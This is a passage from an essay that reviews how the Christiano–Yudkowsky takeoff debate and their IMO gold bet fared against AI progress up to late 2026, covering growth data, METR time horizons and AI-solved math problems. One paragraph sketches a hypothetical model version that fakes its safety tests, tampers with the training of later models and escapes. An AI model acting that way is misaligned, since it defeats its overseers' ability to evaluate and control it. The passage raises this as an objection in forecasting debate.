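One reader thought doubling Yudkowsky's weight after a win was far too much when neither man had spent much effort on the question. They would have raised it by about 5%, and by more if the win came in 2022 than in 2025. Christiano largely agreed and moved the advice about weights into a footnote. He said the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people wanted to compare the two men's models of the world.

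Another commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would agree with Yudkowsky and put the chance well above 16%. An early trader on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, bet the chance of gold down from 58%, but only to 40%. This seems the strongest objection, since a gold medal would then be evidence for the views of anyone optimistic about deep learning, whatever they thought about a sudden takeoff. Christiano said this made him uneasy and that he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the unusual opinion.

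Readers also disputed whether a medal measures mathematical ability in a machine. One reader, who had served on the jury of a harder contest, the Romanian Master of Mathematics, explained that a program can solve most geometry problems by turning them into algebra, a method too slow for human contestants. In 2015 the five easiest problems included two geometry problems and two of other types that suit special-purpose programs. A dedicated system might have scored 35 of the 42 points that year without making any progress on the sixth problem.

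Christiano took this as a reason to forecast the hardest problem separately. But a mechanical rule for picking that problem has its own flaws. A reader noted that a program with the right tool can prove the third problem of 2005, an inequality, in one line. Christiano then estimated a 10% chance that a similar inequality would be picked as the hardest problem during the four years, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would solve it. Together these give a 5% chance of success by this route alone, more than the 4% he had given for solving the hardest problem by any route. He left the forecast unchanged and accepted that he should lose credit if it failed in this way.

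### Five problems out of six

In 2024 Google's AI solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. Christiano had said in advance that bronze or silver would not change his mind, and had put their chance at perhaps 20%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six, just enough for gold.

A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thought at first that OpenAI's announcement did not yet meet the terms, though it came "pretty close". Another thought it satisfied Yudkowsky's wording, which required only that the technical ability exist by the end of 2025. According to a later comment, the Manifold market resolved to yes "with Paul confirming", which meant that Yudkowsky had won his one bit.

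*We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, argued soon afterwards that the medals revealed little about what AI could newly do. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five solved problems were rated 5 to 25. The sixth was rated 50, a level Chen calls "brutal" and had given to only two other IMO problems since 2000. Most years have two hard problems, but 2025 had only this one, and there were no problems rated between 25 and 50 to show how far the new models could go.

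Older systems had already done about as well. In May 2025 Google announced that a version of its Gemini model had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad, and its AlphaProof system had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. Epoch AI did see an advance in reliability, because each company's model produced five proofs in ordinary language without a logical gap while limited to one answer per problem.

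This argument does little to defend Christiano's 8%. It compares the models of July 2025 with those of a few months earlier, while his forecast dates from 2021. If the medals were unsurprising by the summer of 2025, it was because AI had already made most of the progress he considered unlikely. The easy set of problems may well have helped Yudkowsky, since the models scored just enough for their medals. But Christiano had already raised his probability to allow for the chance that one of the four contests would be easy.

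The models won by writing proofs in ordinary language, not by using the special-purpose solvers the former juror had described. They still showed some of the weaknesses Christiano had in mind when he said machines would struggle with the hardest problems. On the first problem, a human contestant can see that removing one line from a triangle of points leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra to show this. On the sixth, which requires creativity and abstraction, neither model found the right answer.

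Christiano's 4% forecast held up through the 2025 contest. His rule for choosing the hardest problem picks problem 6, but switches to problem 3 if problem 6 is geometry, or if problem 6 is algebra and problem 3 is combinatorics. In 2025 problem 6 was combinatorics, so the rule picked it, and no AI solved it. The rule mattered more in 2024, when AlphaProof solved problem 6. That problem was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so the rule picked problem 3, which Google's systems did not solve. Yudkowsky had never given a probability for the hardest problem, so Christiano earned no credit against him for being right.

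He had also addressed this situation in advance, saying that if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, his update would go in the same direction but be "somewhat more limited". By that rule, his probability of a hard takeoff should have risen from 30% to somewhere below 50%, though he gave no exact figure. The rule does not reduce Yudkowsky's bit, which depended only on the gold medal.

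### Betting on growth before the end of the world

Yudkowsky stressed that they settled on the IMO only after he had proposed several other events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. These included ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year, someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model, and the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends. Christiano did not expect many such programmers, and thought society would have to confront the danger from AI long before anyone spent $10 trillion on a model. He would have bet on milder versions, such as training runs that cost $1 billion. He thought events usually weaken a worldview a little rather than refute it.

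But he was happy to bet on growth. He gave a 25% chance that the economy would grow by more than 10% a year after inflation for four consecutive years before 2045. Both men would have to find the accounting plausible and feel that automation caused the growth, rather than something like recovery from a pandemic. Four years of 10% growth make an economy about 46% larger, so this is a much lower bar than the doubling in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff.

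It was hard to define how Yudkowsky could win. He expected no such boom before AI killed everyone, but without a catastrophe he would have to wait until the 2040s to be proved right. Christiano suggested that Yudkowsky should win as soon as there seemed to be too little time left for four years of fast growth, for example if growth jumped from less than 10% one year to 50% the next. Christiano admitted that this was "kind of unsatisfying", because the conditions were somewhat arbitrary and the payment would come right before the end. That timing would leave Yudkowsky no time to spend his winnings and Christiano little time to act on his mistake.

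Changing the terms would have caused other problems. Christiano would have given a higher probability without the 2045 deadline, but then Yudkowsky could hardly ever have won. Using a higher growth rate might have separated their views better, but Christiano thought such growth was less likely, and he expected to learn more from disagreements about more likely events.

One way around the problem is to pay the pessimist first. The economist Bryan Caplan had given Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200 if the world has not ended by 2030. People in the discussion misread the odds and concluded that Yudkowsky gave more than a two-thirds chance of doom by that year, which he had never said. Paying in advance would not settle the argument with Christiano either, because a slow takeoff could also end in catastrophe.

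## Later judgements on whether AI progress has been continuous

The first retrospective was a 2022 summary of the conversation, entered in a writing competition at the University of California, Berkeley. Its author concluded that the two camps had often talked past each other and had offered few predictions that could show which of them was right. Gato, a DeepMind system announced that May, illustrated the problem by using a single network to play video games, caption images and control a robot arm. Some LessWrong readers called it "a gut shock" and others "thoroughly underwhelming", while the median forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus moved about ten years closer. Gato could not serve as evidence for either camp because they had no agreed measure of generality. A gradualist could see a poor first version of a general agent, and a catastrophist could reply that Gato had none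 of the generality that matters.

One reader of the summary said that on benchmarks, AI usually makes a jump at its first success and then improves smoothly, which favours gradualism. The author answered that Yudkowsky mostly expected a new kind of AI, which need not follow the trends of existing systems. The reader thought Yudkowsky should then expect AGI much later, since a new paradigm could take decades or even centuries to arrive.

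### From village idiot to Einstein

In 2008 Yudkowsky used a chart of intelligence on which the village idiot and Einstein sit almost side by side, far above a chimpanzee. In 2025 a user of X wrote that the chart had turned out completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein, partly out of "youthful idealism". But he said this distance made up less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, or about five years. He also said AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. He added that he had won a bet on the matter, evidently the one about the IMO.

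Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who had once worked at MIRI, brought up the exchange on LessWrong. He had long considered the chart the most obvious example of MIRI being wrong about AI. A commenter objected that it was meant to show how much room there is above Einstein, and that no recent evidence bears on this. Shlegeris conceded that he had been careless. Someone, evidently Yudkowsky, replied that Shlegeris had nothing to take back, because the admitted error was about how long AI would take to get from one level to the other.

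Progress from weak to expert ability took longer than Yudkowsky had expected. In his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he had said that "fast" meant weeks or hours, not years or decades. Another reader thought it was too soon to call his expectation a big mistake, because the best language models barely reasoned until December 2024 and two won IMO gold eight months later. That exaggerates the speed, since Google had already reached silver in July 2024, although with more specialised systems.

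Readers also disagreed about why the crossing took years. One suggested that language models reached a roughly human level quickly because they imitate human writing, and that improvement then slowed because text by ordinary people is plentiful but a data set for imitating a brilliant person is hard to assemble. Another replied that the length of the tasks AI can complete had grown at least as fast since then. The first reader, however, was comparing later advances, which each need new research, with a single training run, which takes a network from random settings to something like human ability in months. Whether this counts as a slowdown depends on whether one plots progress within a training run or from one model to the next.

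In the same discussion, a reader who had gone back through part of the 2021 debate thought Christiano looked "mildly better", because he had predicted more investment, revenue and impact before AGI and a smoother rise in coding ability. The reader judged that Yudkowsky had won the IMO bet but found him otherwise hard to grade, since he had mostly declined to make confident predictions.

### The doubling that hasn't happened

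Christiano had defined slow takeoff in terms of world output. By that measure, one commenter thought takeoff had not started, so nobody could yet tell whether it was slow. World output had not doubled in four years, let alone one, and AI had made no discernible difference to it.

The commenter added that anyone who thinks takeoff has started, or expects AGI within a few years, should call this a fast takeoff. Christiano had written that "incredibly powerful AI" would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed, perhaps with the economy growing by 50% a year. If the economy barely changes before AGI arrives, that prediction fails even if benchmark scores rise smoothly. Another reader was mildly surprised by how smooth progress had been, but was still willing to bet at two to one that Christiano's central predictions would fail.

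A commenter wrote in 2021 that if human-level AGI arrived in 2030, Christiano's view implied that the world economy would double in 2029 alone and would already have doubled over 2025 to 2028. Christiano and Cotra mostly took this as a reason to doubt that AGI would come within ten years, while the commenter mostly took it as a reason to doubt slow takeoff.

Two of those four years are now almost over. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, by the government's revised estimate, which would double output in about 16 years. Even if the whole world had grown that fast throughout 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by about 36% in both 2027 and 2028 to double within the four years. Some of the US growth came from investment in building AI rather than from AI making other work more productive. US output per hour was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at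 the low end of its recent range.

These figures make it very hard to expect both AGI by 2030 and a slow takeoff, though a slow takeoff remains possible if AGI arrives later. Christiano seems to have become more doubtful of a slow takeoff as well. According to a commenter who had spoken to him a few days earlier, by the spring of 2026 he gave slow takeoff, as he defines it, only a 40% chance. He had previously put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

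In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen counts "fast" and "slow" takeoff among the concepts he wishes mattered less in AI safety debates, because they are unclear and people define them differently. Readers could take Christiano's 40%, for example, as a concession that AI will leap forward without warning, when it may only mean that AI will improve steadily and too quickly for the economy to keep up.

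### A different kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, argued in 2025 that the smooth progress of language models is little evidence about takeoff, because he does not expect them to become superintelligent. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of learning algorithm. As evidence that such an algorithm exists, he cites the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar repeating units. Its design has to fit into a small genome, and it had little time to evolve after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans have used the same brain to invent farming, computers and rockets.

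His case for a sudden jump is that most of the hard work on a brain-like system would come before it looked impressive. Language models easily get much of their ability by imitating people, but a brain-like system would have to learn from nothing, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond it. A brain-like system would attract little attention or money until it could do something language models can't, and by then its developers would have solved most of the problems.

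Byrnes therefore guesses that getting from a seemingly irrelevant system to superintelligence would take between zero and two years, and perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. He thinks a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train and run a human-level system. If so, tens of thousands of groups could build one, and the size of today's AI companies would not help predict who builds it first.

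He conceded that when a technology could be extremely profitable, people rarely make a sudden breakthrough that someone could have made years earlier. His exceptions were Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases, a new shape of baseball bat and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. These examples support his case weakly, since only nuclear chain reactions changed what countries could do to one another, and turning that discovery into a weapon took an enormous project.

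Readers also questioned the hardware estimate. One noted that the brain has about 100 trillion connections. If each corresponds to one network parameter stored in one byte, the system needs 100 terabytes of memory, thousands of times what a gaming card holds. The comparison is rough, because nobody knows how many parameters are equivalent to a connection. Another reader pointed out that several alternative designs for language models match the standard one without substantially beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. But those alternatives still learn by predicting text, so they are weak evidence about an algorithm that learns in some other way.

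The gradualist reply that Byrnes took most seriously was that a brain-like AI's advantages, such as speed and copying, would appear before it reached human level and make up for its weaknesses. He answered that progress is slow only if something specific holds it back, and he could not think of anything that would stop such a system just short of superintelligence. That is limited evidence that no such obstacle exists, because researchers often discover what holds a technology back only when they try to improve it, and nobody has yet built a brain-like system.

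### Going back over Yudkowsky's list

In the spring of 2026 a LessWrong writer reviewed *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of 43 reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. The writer still agreed with most of the list but concluded that the four years of progress since then had fit Christiano's views better. In his reply to the list, Christiano had correctly expected companies to train AI on large numbers of short tasks, and expected AI to speed up fields such as software engineering while working closely with people. Yudkowsky had warned of sudden capability gains, but the reviewer saw only "gradually more powerful systems" from one release to the next. The reviewer also complained that phrases like "sufficiently powerful" make many of Yudkowsky's claims impossible to test on any existing model.

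One commenter thought the gap between the two men was smaller than the review suggested, and brought up the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Another, who had agreed with Christiano at the time, said the idea that seemed implausible around 2018 was that an AI would improve itself within days or months before anything remotely comparable existed. People now say that MIRI never forecast this, but only could not rule it out. The commenter did not know whether that is true, but was sure that deferring to MIRI's writing would have led to bad predictions.

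Another objection was that danger may not rise steadily with ability. In the commenter's example, several versions of a model seem harmless and pass their safety tests. The next version improves by no more than usual, but that is enough for it to fake the tests, tamper with the training of later models and escape. Until that version, the reviewer's record of smooth releases would look the same whether or not such a danger was coming. This limits what the record can show, but it also means that no amount of smooth progress could count against the warning.

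### Faster, but by how much?

In March 2026, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* judged that exponential improvement was continuing in both revenue and ability, with a possible upward bend as AI began to speed up its own development. The best-known trend comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) says the time horizon doubled about every 3.5 months in 2025, or grew about elevenfold a year. It also reports a big jump at the start of 2026, but warns that the measurement was unreliable.

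Even the IMO result can fit such a trend. One reader calculated that a doubling time of 3.45 months would have led people to expect a gold medal by about the end of 2025. Many people had been using a trend with a doubling time of seven months, which helps explain their surprise. Whether the result counts as a jump depends on which trend is used, so it matters whether anyone had proposed the faster one beforehand.

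In November 2026, METR used internal company data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The attribution matters because progress can speed up without help from AI. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities rose by about 8 points a year before 2024 and about 15 afterwards. A commenter argued that this change came at least 18 months before AI could have helped researchers much with their code.

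Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab credited one model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The October report deserves more weight than his interview remark because it gives figures, but the two may describe different models. The evidence for acceleration is mixed at Google DeepMind and reasonably good at the other company.

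A doubling of speed is also far from foom. A trend that runs twice as fast for a year ends up one year ahead of schedule, and AI Impacts looked for jumps of at least ten years. METR's estimate fits well with Christiano's expectation that AI would be mediocre at improving AI before it became excellent at it. It fits less well with Byrnes's prediction that language models would remain research aids comparable to ordinary programming software, since such aids seem unlikely to cause most of a twofold acceleration.

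### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

The record in mathematics looks much more like a jump. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 LessWrong post by djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. It found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. By AI Impacts' method, this is a discontinuity of more than 30 years, though the comparison alone doesn't show that it reaches the 100 years needed to count as large.

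A smooth rise in ability can produce such a jump, as it did with the first non-stop transatlantic flight. Suppose mathematicians have already solved every problem that takes less than ten years of expert work, and hundreds remain that would take 10 to 30 years. Suppose also that the length of the longest problem an AI can solve doubles every 3.5 months, as it did on METR's software tasks in 2025. The AI then takes about a year to progress from one-year problems to ten-year problems, and it solves no open problems in that time. Over the next six months, its limit more than triples at the same doubling rate, and it solves nearly all of the remaining problems.

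This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how many years of work the remaining problems needed. Still, it shows why both camps can cite the result as support. Gradualists can say that someone who tracked the AI's limit could have predicted the wave of solutions. Catastrophists can answer that people care about solved problems, and that a slightly weaker AI would have solved hardly any.

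Ruthenis, in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, doubts that the results include new ideas. He describes them as counterexamples and similar constructions, built with great labor from known pieces by known methods. He includes the answer to the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, which had a $1 million prize. Djbinder's data give little support to the part about counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. But a proof can also be assembled from known methods, so the count doesn't settle whether AI has had a new idea. Ruthenis was inclined to think, at least in the abstract, that enough training might remove the difference.

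The blogger Scott Alexander once illustrated hard takeoff with an example that includes one of these problems. A toy AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January, and by 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and started building a ring around the Sun. Mathematicians did prove the hypothesis with AI in November 2026, but AI was already far smarter than a cow a month earlier. Language models had won IMO gold 16 months before the proof, and GPT-3 was writing passable web pages in 2020. The proof did not come with anything like the ring, and the American economy was growing at about 4% that year.
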